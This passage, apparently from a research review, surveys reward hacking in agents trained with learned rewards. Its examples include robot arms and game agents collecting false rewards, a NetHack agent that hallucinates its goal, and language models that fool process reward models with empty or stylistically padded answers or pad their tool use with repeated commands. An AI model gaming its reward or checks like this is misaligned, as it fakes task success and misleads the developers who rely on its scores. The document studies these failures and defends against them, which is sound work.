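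The camera view isn't fixed in Minigrid and Crafter, so Huang and colleagues measured timing instead. They counted the steps from when an agent received a reward to when it actually reached the goal. If a reward arrives at step 40 and the agent reaches the object at step 52, the offset is +12, and the reward was a false positive when it came. A negative offset means the reward came after the agent reached the object, so the model had missed a success.

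A reward that comes two steps before the goal may help an agent that goes on to reach it. An early reward does damage when the agent collects it and never reaches the goal, and Huang and colleagues don't explain how they count the offset for such an attempt.

In Minigrid they found many negative offsets as well as positive ones. They blame the game's abstract shapes, which look nothing like the pictures CLIP learned from. Yet the same models had recognised more than 96 per cent of true matches in held-out Minigrid recordings, so the test before training also underestimated how often the models would miss successes. Minigrid had the largest drop in score, and both kinds of error were frequent there.

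The instructions themselves may also have contributed to the Crafter result. Huang and colleagues found that they held the agent back, because a fixed list can't account for events such as a zombie attack. Crafter's score also counts many achievements that have little to do with diamonds. For both reasons, even an agent with a perfect reward model might have scored below DEIR.

It is also unclear whether finishing would have earned these agents more than the false rewards did. Huang and colleagues made sure that it would in the programmed experiment, but here the only limit was the cap of 2.0 per instruction. In principle, an agent could earn the full amount for every instruction on the list without following any of them. The study reports these agents' scores and reward maps, but doesn't compare their language reward with that of a completed run.

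### A robot arm whose reward rose without success

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison that the game experiments lack. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, they trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a nut and place it on a peg, a task called Assemble-Nut from the MetaWorld benchmark. The reward came from Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose VLM with about eight billion parameters. At every time step, the VLM received the task description and images from the attempt so far, and output 1 if it judged the task complete and 0 if not. The agent received no other reward. Its learning algorithm, IBRL, starts from a policy that imitates demonstrations and then improves on it by trial and error.

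In five training runs with different random seeds, the reward from the vision-language model (VLM) rose while true success stayed at zero. The VLM often classified the task as successful too early, sometimes when the arm was only picking up the nut.

The same algorithm did better with correct rewards, given once at the end of each attempt, reaching peak success rates of roughly 60 to 80 per cent on the study's MetaWorld tasks. The set-up was slightly different, but the comparison makes the VLM's rewards by far the most likely reason for the failure.

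A test on demonstrations suggests that exploiting this loophole yielded more reward than finishing the task. Gumbsch and colleagues took three correct demonstrations and cut each into clips running from the start to each successive time step. The VLM accepted 0.6 per cent of the clips in which the nut was already on the peg and 5.3 per cent of those in which it wasn't, so it was almost nine times as likely to reward unfinished work.

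At those rates, a correct 100-step demonstration would earn at most about five rewards. An agent that found a position the VLM mistook for success would earn more by holding it for just six steps. If it held the nut in such a position from step 30 until the attempt ended at step 100, it would get about 70 rewards. If it instead carried on at step 60 and placed the nut on the peg, it would get about 30 and then almost nothing. Better exploration therefore wouldn't fix this.

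Some uncertainty remains because the clips come from demonstrations, not the agent's own attempts, and clips from the same demonstration are nearly identical. Gumbsch and colleagues also don't describe how the trained arm moved, so it is a plausible guess that the arm held the nut. But the run has the pattern that defines reward hacking in sparse-reward tasks, and the pattern appeared with every seed.

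Querying a VLM at every step is too slow for most real robots, so in their other experiments Gumbsch and colleagues queried it only once, at the end of each attempt. On a task of putting a can into the right container, the VLM labelled all the finished clips as successes, but also 26.1 per cent of the unfinished ones. An agent that ends an attempt in a position the VLM wrongly labels a success gets the full reward, so it has no reason to go on. Agents trained on this reward struggled to learn the task.

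The opposite error occurred when the arm had to pull a box with a stick. The VLM rejected every demonstration clip, including those that showed the completed task. An agent that relied on the VLM for this task would probably fail too, but because it received no reward signal. Someone who saw only the success rates could easily attribute both failures to reward hacking.

On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, the same kind of VLM reward also gave frequent false positives. It produced a policy that was weaker than one trained with a correct reward, but still somewhat useful. Rewriting the VLM's instruction with the help of demonstrations made the robot perform as well as it did with the correct reward.

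### Goals that fit in a picture

Language rewards have also trained agents that did what the text described. Rocamonde and colleagues' humanoid succeeded in 100 per cent of attempts at kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits, and in 64 per cent of attempts at putting its hands on its hips. For each pose they trained four agents and picked the version with the highest CLIP reward. One of the researchers then watched 100 attempts and counted an attempt as successful if the humanoid held the pose for at least half the time.

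Choosing the version with the highest CLIP reward makes the result more convincing, because this procedure would have tended to select any agent that had found a way to get a higher reward without kneeling. The rating wasn't independent, though, and Rocamonde and colleagues admit that it may be biased.

These tasks suit an image-based reward unusually well. A single picture shows whether the robot is kneeling, its earlier actions don't matter, and there is no final step for the agent to delay. The success rate for kneeling still depended heavily on appearance. It was 36 per cent with the simulator's original colours and camera. More realistic textures raised it to 91 per cent, and a better camera position raised it to 100 per cent.

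Baumli and colleagues similarly found that the wording of the goal had a large effect on how well their agents actually performed on simulated Android phones. Text that described the result, for example as a screenshot of the app on Android, worked better than a command to open the app. They suggest this is because CLIP learned from picture captions, which describe what is visible.

Neither experiment involved a long sequence of stages like Montezuma's Revenge. Huang and colleagues note that LEARN succeeded in that game only on separate short tasks, and that the agent struggled when they tried to extend the method to the full game. But a short task doesn't guarantee success, since the nut assembly lasted at most 100 steps.

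### Simplified games and extra rewards

The method behind ELLM- worked well in its original form. In 2023, Du and colleagues used a language model to suggest goals to an agent in Crafter and rewarded the agent for achieving them. But according to Huang and colleagues, they used a modified version of the game. The agent chose from a smaller set of actions, including some ready-made sequences of moves, and the system read information from the game's internal state. In the unmodified game, the agent did no better than agents with only an exploration bonus.

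Both simplifications reduce the opportunities for exploitation. Ready-made sequences shorten the task, so fewer steps can receive a wrong reward. With internal game data, the reward model doesn't have to interpret the screen. The result is fair evidence that suggestions from a language model can guide exploration, but the experiment didn't test whether a model can judge raw gameplay.

Other successful systems add a reward for completing the task. Tan and colleagues compared three training methods on eight real robot tasks, including insertion, folding and assembly. Imitating 50 demonstrations gave a success rate of 9.8 per cent. Reinforcement learning with only a completion reward gave 68.0 per cent, and adding their progress model's shaping reward gave 95.2 per cent, after about an hour of practice per task.

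The last two also used different learning algorithms on the real robots, so the shaping reward may not account for the whole gain. In simulation, their final success rates were almost equal, at 79.9 and 81.0 per cent, and the shaping reward mainly sped up learning. Agents with it needed 395 attempts to reach 80 per cent of their final success rate, compared with 560 without it.

Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, kept a true completion reward and tried two sources of intermediate rewards. One was a progress estimate from a Gemini model that looked at shuffled video frames. The other used no language at all. A network learned to tell the robot's successful attempts from its failed ones, and gave each step a probability f of belonging to a success. The robot's reward at that step was

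task reward + λ log(f / (1 − f))

with the logarithm clipped to a fixed range. At f = 0.9 the logarithm is about 2.2, and at f = 0.1 it is about −2.2.

On 16 simulated kitchen tasks, the reward learned from the robot's own attempts led to faster learning and higher final success than the Gemini estimates. One likely advantage is that further attempts correct the learned reward. If the robot finds a dead end that earns a high reward, its failures there become new training examples that lower the reward, whereas a fixed VLM keeps making the same mistake. The method needs some successes to learn from, and in these tasks the robot started with a pretrained policy.

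### Reward models that suit the task

General-purpose VLMs can do harm even when the agent has no chance to search for their mistakes. In *Large Reward Models*, robots learned by imitating recorded behaviour and gave more weight to behaviour with a higher progress score. The scores came either from Qwen3-VL without special training or from a version trained to judge robots. The figures are success rates over 60 trials:

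| Task | No scores | Qwen3-VL | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a giraffe in a bowl | 38.3% | 45.0% | 56.7% |
| Put a can on a cube | 43.3% | 31.7% | 55.0% |
| Open a drawer | 46.7% | 18.3% | 61.7% |
| Take a tissue out of a box | 8.3% | 95.0% | 88.3% |

Some of these differences are small enough to be chance, such as Qwen3-VL's results with the giraffe and the can. But its scores clearly helped with the tissue and hurt with the drawer. The robots only imitated existing recordings, so the drawer result can't come from an agent seeking out false positives. Even without such an agent, scores that favour the wrong recordings are enough to make a policy worse.

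Tan and colleagues fine-tuned their progress model on one human demonstration of each new task. Without this step, success on three real-world tasks fell from 85.0 to 63.2 per cent because the model sometimes rewarded poor actions and penalised good ones.

A larger model is a less reliable remedy. Rocamonde and colleagues could teach kneeling only with the largest CLIP model, but when Gumbsch and colleagues replaced their eight-billion-parameter VLM with one four times as large on two MetaWorld tasks, the trained agents performed about the same or worse. Showing the VLM the full video, or asking it to explain its answers, also led to worse agents.

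Even a specialised reward model may not work on every task. *RoboReward*'s model had helped a real robot learn to open a drawer, but it produced no useful policies when Gumbsch and colleagues used it on their simulated tasks. They had rescaled its scores from 1–5 to 0–1, so they also tried the original scores and a yes-or-no version, but neither gave consistent success. They suspect that a model trained mostly on recordings of real robots doesn't transfer well to simulated ones.

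## Individual cases discovered by watching the agent

Scores can show that an agent earned reward without doing its task, but not what it did instead. In the nut-assembly experiment, for example, nobody described how the robot arm moved. Other researchers have identified the loophole by watching their agents.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contains 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, 16 of them previously undocumented. Such accounts can show that a behaviour occurs and how someone noticed it, but not how common it is. Dharna and colleagues asked for stories in which AI had surprised its creators, so they were unlikely to hear about training runs that went as planned, and they couldn't collect exploits that nobody noticed. The same limits apply to the roughly 60 examples in *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020).

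Three of the four cases below involve no language but show how intermediate rewards that look sensible can fail. The fourth adds a reward from a language model.

### A boat that never finished the race

In the computer game CoastRunners, boats race around a course, and players score points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the company's researchers trained an agent to maximise the score, which they assumed would reflect the goal of finishing the race.

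The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit the same three targets over and over, arriving each time just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. Even so, it scored 20 per cent more on average than human players.

OpenAI reports that the agent scored more by circling than a boat can get by completing the course normally, so circling was a loophole. The agent also beat human players' scores, but that is weaker evidence because human players mostly try to win the race.

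Because the targets return after being hit, the boat can earn more by circling in the lagoon than by finishing the race. This flaw in the reward rule is easy to miss because a boat that follows the route also hits targets. Suppose a race takes two minutes and passes 30 targets worth 10 points each, for a total of 300. If the three targets in the lagoon gave points only once, they would add up to 30 points. If they return every ten seconds, circling earns 180 points a minute and passes the race's total after 100 seconds. Dharna and colleagues point out that the agent probably wouldn't have learned to circle on a course without a lagoon, so designers have to examine the environment along with the reward.

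Krakovna and colleagues treat the points as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it wasn't potential-based. This explains the circling, but making the points potential-based would not have fixed it unless the agent also got a reward for finishing. The score was the agent's only reward, so if the points had cancelled out, every policy would have earned the same.

### Enemies whose shields grow back

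*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) introduced a set of small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. Each unit in a team is controlled by a separate agent, and the team fights opponents controlled by the game's built-in AI. The aim is to win as many battles as possible. By default, the team gets rewards for damaging and killing enemies, plus a bonus for winning.

A team must inflict damage to win, but rewarding damage can also encourage agents to prolong a fight. Units of the Protoss, one of the game's three races, have shields that absorb damage and slowly grow back. In a first-hand account to Dharna and colleagues, Mikayel Samvelyan, who helped create the benchmark, described agents that let Protoss units they could have killed recover their shields, then damaged them again.

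Whether this pays depends on how fast the shields grow. Suppose killing the last enemy is worth 100, including the bonus for winning, and its shield is worth 50 in damage and takes 30 steps to return. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 30 steps away counts for 74 per cent of its value. Breaking the shield every 30 steps forever is then worth

50 × (0.74 + 0.74² + 0.74³ + …) ≈ 142

which is more than winning at once. If the shield took 60 steps to return, the cycle would be worth only about 60, and the same reward rule would favour winning.

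*Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports what seems to be the same exploit. Its agents mastered every battle in the benchmark except one, in which three Stalkers fight five Zealots. Stalkers can shoot from a distance but lose at close quarters, so they do best by shooting and then running away. After training briefly, the agents won almost every time. Then their average return rose quickly while their win rate fell and became unstable.

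The paper infers from this that the agents had learned to keep enemies alive for their shields, but it doesn't describe a recorded battle in which they did so. Samvelyan's account makes the inference more convincing. The training curves also show that the agents knew how to win before they switched to something that earned more reward, so a failure to discover how to win can't be the explanation.

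Removing the shaping reward didn't prevent exploitation either. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues about early experiments without it, in which the rewards rose as hoped. When the researchers looked at the behaviour, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the area where they controlled their units, so that the game's own program took over and fought the battle for them. The researchers fixed this by changing what happened at the boundary.

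### Staying near the top of the dungeon

To win NetHack, a player has to descend through about 50 dungeon levels, retrieve an amulet and return to the surface. Agents almost never do this by chance, so researchers commonly train them on the game's score, which goes up when the player kills monsters, collects gold or reaches new levels.

The NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge ranked entries first by how often they ascended (won the game) and then by their median score. No entry ascended, so the score decided the ranking. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty et al., 2022) reports that many teams raised their scores at the expense of progress through the dungeon. Some entries deliberately stayed on the top levels, which protected weak characters from dangerous monsters. Staying there probably also contributed to the many deaths from starvation, because characters that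 don't explore run out of food. The winning entry had a median score of 5,300, while human players who ascend average 6.98 million.

Dharna and colleagues describe this as agents learning to "camp" on early levels and kill monsters repeatedly. The evidence that the agents learned it is weak, because people wrote the top three entries by hand, and the best neural entry was a hybrid that learned how to fight but followed fixed rules for choosing between fighting and its other skills. *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024) explains that the winner, AutoAscend, stays on the first level until its character reaches experience level 8. In the games analysed in *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023), AutoAscend either stayed on the first level for very many turns or descended quickly, to as far as dungeon level 11.

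Agents trained on the score often descended instead. In *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), agents playing as monks reached dungeon level 5.4 on average. *Motif* describes a score-trained agent that descended before its character was strong enough, because new levels brought points and gold. The competition is therefore good evidence that people will optimise a flawed score when a ranking depends on it, but poor evidence of reward hacking by learning agents.

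*BALROG* (2024) proposes a different measure of progress, based on records of human games. An agent's score is the win rate of human players who reached the same dungeon level or the same experience level, whichever rate is higher. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) still trains agents on the game score but also reports this measure.

### How *Motif* turns game messages into rewards

*Motif* bases its reward on a language model's comparisons of NetHack's text messages, and this reward can replace the game score or add to it. The messages appear on 10 to 20 per cent of the game's screens, and *Motif* treats them as captions for what is happening. The language model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, was given the messages from 500,000 pairs of screens, taken from games played by agents at various stages of training.

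The developers prompted Llama 2 to describe what it knew about NetHack, compare the two messages and choose the better one, or neither. They also instructed it to prefer agents that maximise the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down stairs. They then trained a small network to give each message a number r that fitted these choices, counting "neither" as half a vote for each message. Llama 2 was not directly involved in training the agent.

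The agent doesn't receive r directly. If r is below a threshold ε, the reward is zero. Otherwise it is

r / N³

where N is the number of times the message has appeared in the current game. The developers set ε at the median, so about half the rewards become zero. This removes some of the noise from Llama 2's less reliable choices.

Dividing by N³ makes repetition almost worthless. A message with r = 1 earns 1 the first time, 0.125 the second and 0.037 the third, and the total never exceeds about 1.2. An agent can't keep collecting reward from one message the way the CoastRunners boat did from three targets. But the count applies to the exact wording, so killing a newt and killing a gecko each earn the full reward the first time.

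When the developers removed the division, agents fell into endless loops. Llama 2 favoured messages about armour and weapons, which are useful in NetHack, but the agents' set of actions didn't allow them to use these objects, so they kept pursuing something they couldn't achieve. The language-based reward encouraged useless behaviour, even though the language model's advice was sensible for a human player.

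With the division in place, agents trained only on the language reward got higher game scores, killed more monsters and survived longer than agents trained on the score. They killed their own pet in about 33 per cent of games, while the score-trained agents, which gained points by killing it, did so in 99 per cent. On these measures, the language reward encouraged more human-like play than the score did.

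### Hallucinating the goal

The developers also tried a much harder task, finding a character called the oracle more than five levels down. The game environment gives a reward of 50 for this and nothing on the way. Agents trained on that reward alone made no meaningful progress. When the developers added the language reward, agents succeeded about 30 per cent of the time, but they almost never left the first level. The developers inspected the agents' behaviour and found this sequence:

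1. The agent survives for thousands of steps on the first level until it meets a yellow mould, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. It kills the mould and eats the corpse, which makes its character hallucinate.
3. It looks for another monster and stays close without attacking, even if the monster attacks first.
4. Because the character is hallucinating, the monster appears on the screen as a series of other creatures, such as a yeti.
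5. If the agent survives long enough, the monster eventually appears as the oracle. The environment detects an oracle next to the agent and marks the task as complete.

The agent exploited the environment's success check, which was based on what appeared on the screen and ignored the hallucination, rather than a mistake by Llama 2. The weights of the two rewards support this reading. Success counted for 10 × 50 = 500 and a new message with r = 1 counted for 0.1, so before discounting, one hallucinated oracle earned as much reward as 5,000 such messages. Once a few attempts had earned this reward, training made the behaviour more common.

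The language reward contributed the skills, since an agent that dies early rarely gets to eat a yellow mould, let alone survive beside a hostile monster afterwards. *Motif* calls the result "misalignment by composition", meaning that optimising two rewards together produces misaligned behaviour even though optimising either one alone produces aligned behaviour.

That description makes the environment's reward look slightly better than it was. The faulty check was there all along, and agents trained on that reward alone behaved no worse only because they almost never earned it. A stronger learner might have found the same trick without any help from language. Krakovna and colleagues argue more generally that a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss, so specifying the task correctly matters more as algorithms improve. In *Motif*, agents also completed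 the oracle task much more consistently with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 as the judge than with two smaller versions. If they used the same trick, the better judge made the exploit easier to reach.

Dharna and colleagues report a success rate of 40 per cent but don't explain why it differs from the 30 per cent in the original paper. The 30 per cent figure has the clearer basis because it comes from a comparison averaged over ten training runs. Both figures count hallucinated oracles as successes, so neither measures how often the agent found the real one.

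### A reworded prompt and a stricter check

The developers then gave Llama 2 a prompt with almost the same meaning. The new prompt used "message" instead of "description", asked the model to comment on its uncertainty, and asked which message was more likely to show improvement towards the goal. Agents trained with the resulting reward went down through the dungeon to look for the oracle, as intended. The success check still had the same flaw, but these agents didn't settle on exploiting it.

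Rewording the prompt changed some of Llama 2's choices, which altered the rewards for messages and so the skills the agents developed first. The comparison doesn't show which change mattered, or whether the new prompt is safer in general. The two prompts produced no significant difference on the task of maximising the game score. *Motif* suggests that wording matters less when many kinds of behaviour can achieve the goal. The effect of rewording is therefore hard to predict, and a prompt that works well on one task may lead to an exploit on another.

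The developers also repaired the success check so that finding the oracle counted only if the agent's character wasn't hallucinating. Agents trained on this version with the original prompt and both rewards still solved the task, though less often than before. With the language reward alone, they did only slightly better than the baselines. The developers expected a prompt mentioning the oracle to help, since the oracle is in only one of the dungeon's two branches and the original prompt gave Llama 2 no instruction to favour that branch.

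## Language models rewarded for steps or for items on a checklist

A language model's task may be to give a correct answer, complete a job such as repairing a program, or write a good response. Developers can reward the model for individual reasoning steps or for meeting the criteria on a checklist. The model may then learn to write steps that look sound, or to meet the easy criteria, while its answers stay wrong or get worse.

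### How step scores become a reward

A language model's state is the prompt plus everything it has written so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of one). The reward is usually zero until the response is complete, and developers commonly set the discount factor γ to 1 (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*).

A process reward model scores each step. People can create its training data by marking each step right or wrong. A cheaper method is to have a language model continue from each step several times and label the step by how often the model reaches the correct answer. According to research that Yang and colleagues cite, these automated labels are often worse than human ones.

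The obvious way to use the step scores is to add them up, as in any other return. When γ is 1, later steps count as much as earlier ones. If a model solves a problem in five steps that score 0.9 each, it gets 4.5, but if it restates the problem in twenty harmless sentences that score 0.95 each, it gets 19. Penalties favor shorter responses instead. If a sound step scores 0 and a mistake scores −1, the safest response is an empty one, because it can't contain a mistake.

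Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame the adding-up for much of the reward hacking that process reward models cause. They credit each step with the lowest score from that step onwards, instead of the sum. An invented example shows the difference for whole solutions:

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Padded, with one serious error | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
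| One empty sentence | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Summing the step scores favours the padded solution with the error, and taking the minimum puts it last. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, training on the sum collapsed almost immediately, while training on the minimum did about as well as rewarding correct final answers. But the minimum ranks the empty sentence first, because a response with one unobjectionable step has no low-scoring step. Cheng and colleagues got their best results by also checking the final answers to about a tenth of the problems.

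### High step scores without correct answers

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested process reward models for mathematics from two families. The Skywork models estimate the chance that a solution will succeed, so Tiwari and colleagues used the score of the last step as the reward. The Qwen model looks for the first error, so they used the lowest score of any step. Neither reward adds up the step scores, so padding a solution with extra steps cannot explain the results.

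They began by editing existing solutions. Rewording a solution barely changed its score, as it should. Changing the numbers in the question so that the solution no longer matched lowered Qwen's score by 0.85 on average and Skywork's by 0.45. But inserting a made-up assumption into the reasoning lowered Skywork's score by only 0.15, and deleting the question lowered Qwen's by only 0.07.

Next, they searched for strings of tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. With 100 added tokens, the average score the smaller Skywork model gave on eight new problems rose from 0.305 to 0.924. The successful strings consisted mostly of formatting and connecting words such as "therefore". The larger Skywork model's average rose only from 0.320 to 0.377, and Qwen's fell slightly.

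Finally, they trained a small language model on 2024 problems from AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, with the step scores as its only reward. With the smaller Skywork model as judge, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3 to 4 per cent. With Qwen as judge, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero.

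In the Qwen run, the language model learned to answer every problem with a single sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step. The sentence made no mathematical claim, so the judge found no error in it and gave it the highest possible reward. A real solution could at best match that reward, and it risked earning less if the judge marked down a step.

The search for token strings, in which Qwen had looked like the safest of the three judges, could only add text to solutions that already contained errors. It therefore didn't test responses with no solution at all, which the language model could produce during training.

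The Skywork run produced elaborate solutions that were still wrong. To find out what the judge was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained model's solutions to 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 before training and 0.641 after, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. So 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43 per cent, depended on style.

The other 57 per cent remained after rewording, but accuracy hardly changed, so it doesn't reflect better reasoning. The model had apparently also learned to write content that the judge scored highly but that didn't lead to correct answers. The experiment can't show how much a better reward would have achieved, because the language model had only 1.5 billion parameters and solved almost none of the problems at the start, and Tiwari and colleagues did not train a comparison model on correct answers.

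### Why developers mostly reward the final result

DeepSeek reached a similar verdict in its 2025 report on R1, a reasoning model that it trained mainly with automatic checks of final answers. The report lists process reward models, which score individual reasoning steps, among the methods that had not worked. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct, and concluded that using a learned model to judge steps inevitably leads to reward hacking. It still found such models useful for choosing among finished responses, where the language model isn't trained on their mistaken scores.

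Current methods for training agents that use tools rely mainly on outcome rewards, according to *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026), which cites the technical reports on GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3. All three models come from Chinese developers that publish their models' weights, so the reports provide little evidence of how companies with closed models train theirs.

Outcome rewards also have a weakness, which is the main argument for checking steps. If only the final answer counts, a model gets full reward for a lucky guess, and useless actions in a successful attempt get as much credit as useful ones.

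Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OpenReward*, saw something similar while training a model to judge which of two long answers was better. The model could search Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical literature before deciding. When they rewarded only correct verdicts, with no intermediate rewards, the model stopped searching and answered directly, and its performance dropped noticeably. Searching would have earned more reward by producing more correct verdicts, so the outcome reward alone had left the model stuck on a worse strategy.

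### Rewards for using tools and completing stages

To get the *OpenReward* model to search, Hu and colleagues added a reward for choosing suitable tools, but paid it only when the verdict was correct:

reward = verdict + 0.5 × tool choice, if the verdict is correct

When they removed the condition, the model searched excessively, both in training and in later tests. They call this reward hacking and suggest that the model was rewarded too much for good tool choices in attempts that ended in the wrong verdict. The extra searching was easier to learn than doing the task properly, even though a correct verdict still earned more reward than a wrong one. Doubling the weight of the tool reward while keeping the condition made no significant difference, which suggests that the condition mattered more than the size of the reward.

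*Lean4AgenticRL* applies the same idea to longer jobs, such as fixing faults in software. The agent first writes a plan with several stages, and each stage has conditions that should hold when it ends. Code checks the conditions that it can decide, and a language model judges the rest. A stage scores +1 if its conditions hold and −1 if they don't. Together with the result of the whole job, this gives each step one of four rewards:

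| | Stage conditions hold | Stage conditions fail |
|---|---|---|
| Job succeeds | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Job fails | −0.8 | −1.2 |

Even the worst stage of a successful job earns more than the best stage of a failed one, but an agent can still gain by misleading the judge. For example, Wang and colleagues point out that if a condition requires repeated attempts to fix and retest the program, an agent could meet it by running the same test several times without fixing anything.

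They therefore added a penalty for repeated commands, commands that do nothing and similar empty actions, all of which ordinary code can detect. The penalty can only lower an agent's reward. They trained a nine-billion-parameter model for 30 steps with and without it. Without the penalty, repeated commands became 66.8 per cent more common than in the untrained model, and the agent also filled its attempts with commands that printed text or served as placeholders. That agent solved 49.4 per cent of the problems in SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of real software faults, compared with 56.0 per cent for the agent trained with the penalty.

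The untrained model had solved 44.0 per cent with the same planning procedure. Training on the exploited reward therefore still improved the agent, but only by about half as much as it could have without the exploitation. This loss is much milder than the collapse in the *Reward Under Attack* experiments, probably because the *Lean4AgenticRL* agent was also rewarded for solving the problem.

Wang and colleagues also compared the full method with training on outcomes alone. The outcome-only agent improved for 15 training steps but fell back to about its starting level by step 20, while the agent with stage rewards kept improving for all 30. The researchers suspect that outcome rewards had reinforced useless steps within successful attempts. The curves support using stage rewards, but they don't show whether the outcome-only agent was exploiting its reward or became unstable for some other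 reason.

### When every attempt in a group fails

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a variant of it. The language model makes several attempts at the same task, and GRPO compares them with one another. It makes the behaviour in attempt i more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (Rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

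If every attempt in a group fails and earns zero, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. With a 5 per cent chance of success and eight attempts per group, this happens in 0.95⁸ ≈ 66 per cent of groups. Intermediate rewards are attractive because they give failed attempts different scores.

But dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences, so a tiny shaping reward can influence training almost as strongly as completing the task. Suppose four attempts all fail and earn shaping rewards of 0, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06. Their average is 0.03 and their standard deviation is 0.022, so the best attempt gets an advantage of 1.34. If the developer makes the shaping rewards ten times smaller, the standard deviation shrinks tenfold too, and the advantage is still 1.34. One success among four attempts gets an advantage of 1.73, however large the reward for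 success is.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026), a study by an independent researcher, traced a series of training collapses to this effect. The agents played text-based games, including one with household tasks, and had to predict what they would observe after each action. A fixed rule scored each prediction against the real observation, and the agent earned 0.1 times the change in its score. These rewards could total at most 0.1 over a whole attempt, while completing a household task earned 10.

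Training collapsed in all eleven runs that kept this reward and the standard form of GRPO. On the household tasks, the agents ended up predicting their observations almost perfectly but completing almost none of the tasks. Wang compares this to the "dark room" problem in the philosophy of mind, which asks why a creature that wants to avoid surprises doesn't stay in a dark room.

Although the rewards look like potential-based shaping, the theorem doesn't cover them because the score depends on the agent's own predictions as well as the state of the game. The form of GRPO that Wang used also treats each step as a separate sample, so it divides by the spread of the step rewards. In a failed group, these rewards can remain large relative to everything else even when their sum is tiny.

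Two further experiments support this explanation. Wang trained agents with shaping weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and all of them ended with success rates of 0 or 1 per cent. When Wang kept the shaping reward and removed only the division by the standard deviation, success returned to the level of comparable agents without the reward. Completing a task always earned far more reward than perfect predictions, so the agents failed because of how the training algorithm handled the small shaping reward, not because they had found a loophole that earned more reward than finishing.

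The same arithmetic applies to rewards from a language-model judge, although no language model judged the predictions in these runs. *Lean4AgenticRL* divides by the standard deviation within each stage, and it uses stage rewards in some situations, including when every attempt in a group has failed. Before any penalties, the only difference in reward within such a group is between −0.8 and −1.2, and some of those verdicts come from a language model. Ranking every success above every failure gives no protection there, because the group has no successes.

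### Progress that a program can check exactly

In *TEV*, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) avoid the judge's errors by building each task backwards from its solution. In one task, the agent must turn six months of messy retail data into a clean database. A program generates the correct data, then damages it in known ways, so it can compare the agent's files with the right answer after every turn. This comparison gives a progress score Φ from 0 to 1.

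The score is a weighted sum over parts of the job, but a part gets no more credit than the weakest part it depends on. For instance, a correct total calculated from a wrong table earns nothing. Hu and colleagues also tried 14 ways of cheating on each task and accepted the task for training only if every one scored 0.

An attempt that ends with progress Φ earns

reward = (1 if the agent submits a correct solution, otherwise 0) + 0.25 × Φ

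A successful attempt earns 1.25 and a failed one at most 0.25, so partial progress can never earn more reward than completion within a single attempt. Unlike potential-based shaping, the method lets the model keep the progress reward at the end. If the program subtracted it, all failed attempts would earn zero again and the model would learn nothing from them.

However, a policy that succeeds less often can still earn more reward on average if it gets much further in its failed attempts, as in the earlier example of partial credit for half a task. Hu and colleagues prove that with a weight of 0.25, this can happen only if the two success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points. Most comparisons on hard tasks meet this condition, because success rates on those tasks are often below 20 per cent.

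Hu and colleagues cite Wang's collapsed runs and acknowledge that the weight of 0.25 cancels out when every attempt in a group fails. They argue that their method is safe because Φ measures real progress towards the solution. In 24 groups of eight attempts at the retail task, no attempt earned the reward for success, but the progress scores differed within every group.

They measured a modest benefit. They trained a nine-billion-parameter model with and without the progress reward and tested it on long computing and mathematics tasks, with five attempts at each. With the progress reward, the average score was 0.29 rather than 0.25, and the share of tasks solved at least once was 11 per cent rather than 6 per cent. These percentages fit a set of 18 tasks, so the model probably solved two tasks instead of one.

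A third version gave the agent its current progress score after every turn instead of the change in progress. The agent's attempts were longer, and more of them ran out of space before it submitted anything. A robot that receives its progress score as a reward at every step has a similar incentive to postpone finishing. The problem came from how often the agent was rewarded, so the exact score made no difference.

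Exact checking also requires knowing the complete solution in advance. This is possible for the damaged databases, which Hu and colleagues can generate by the thousand, but there is no single correct reply to a worried parent. Developers use rubrics for tasks like that.

### What a checklist rewards

A rubric adds up points for separate criteria, so a response can do well on many of them while failing to do what the user needed. The model can't earn more by repeating a criterion or delaying the end of its response, because a grader usually applies the rubric once, to the finished response.

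In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separately examined graders that misapply the rubric and rubrics that reward the wrong things. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, once with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three frontier models not used in training then graded the same responses.

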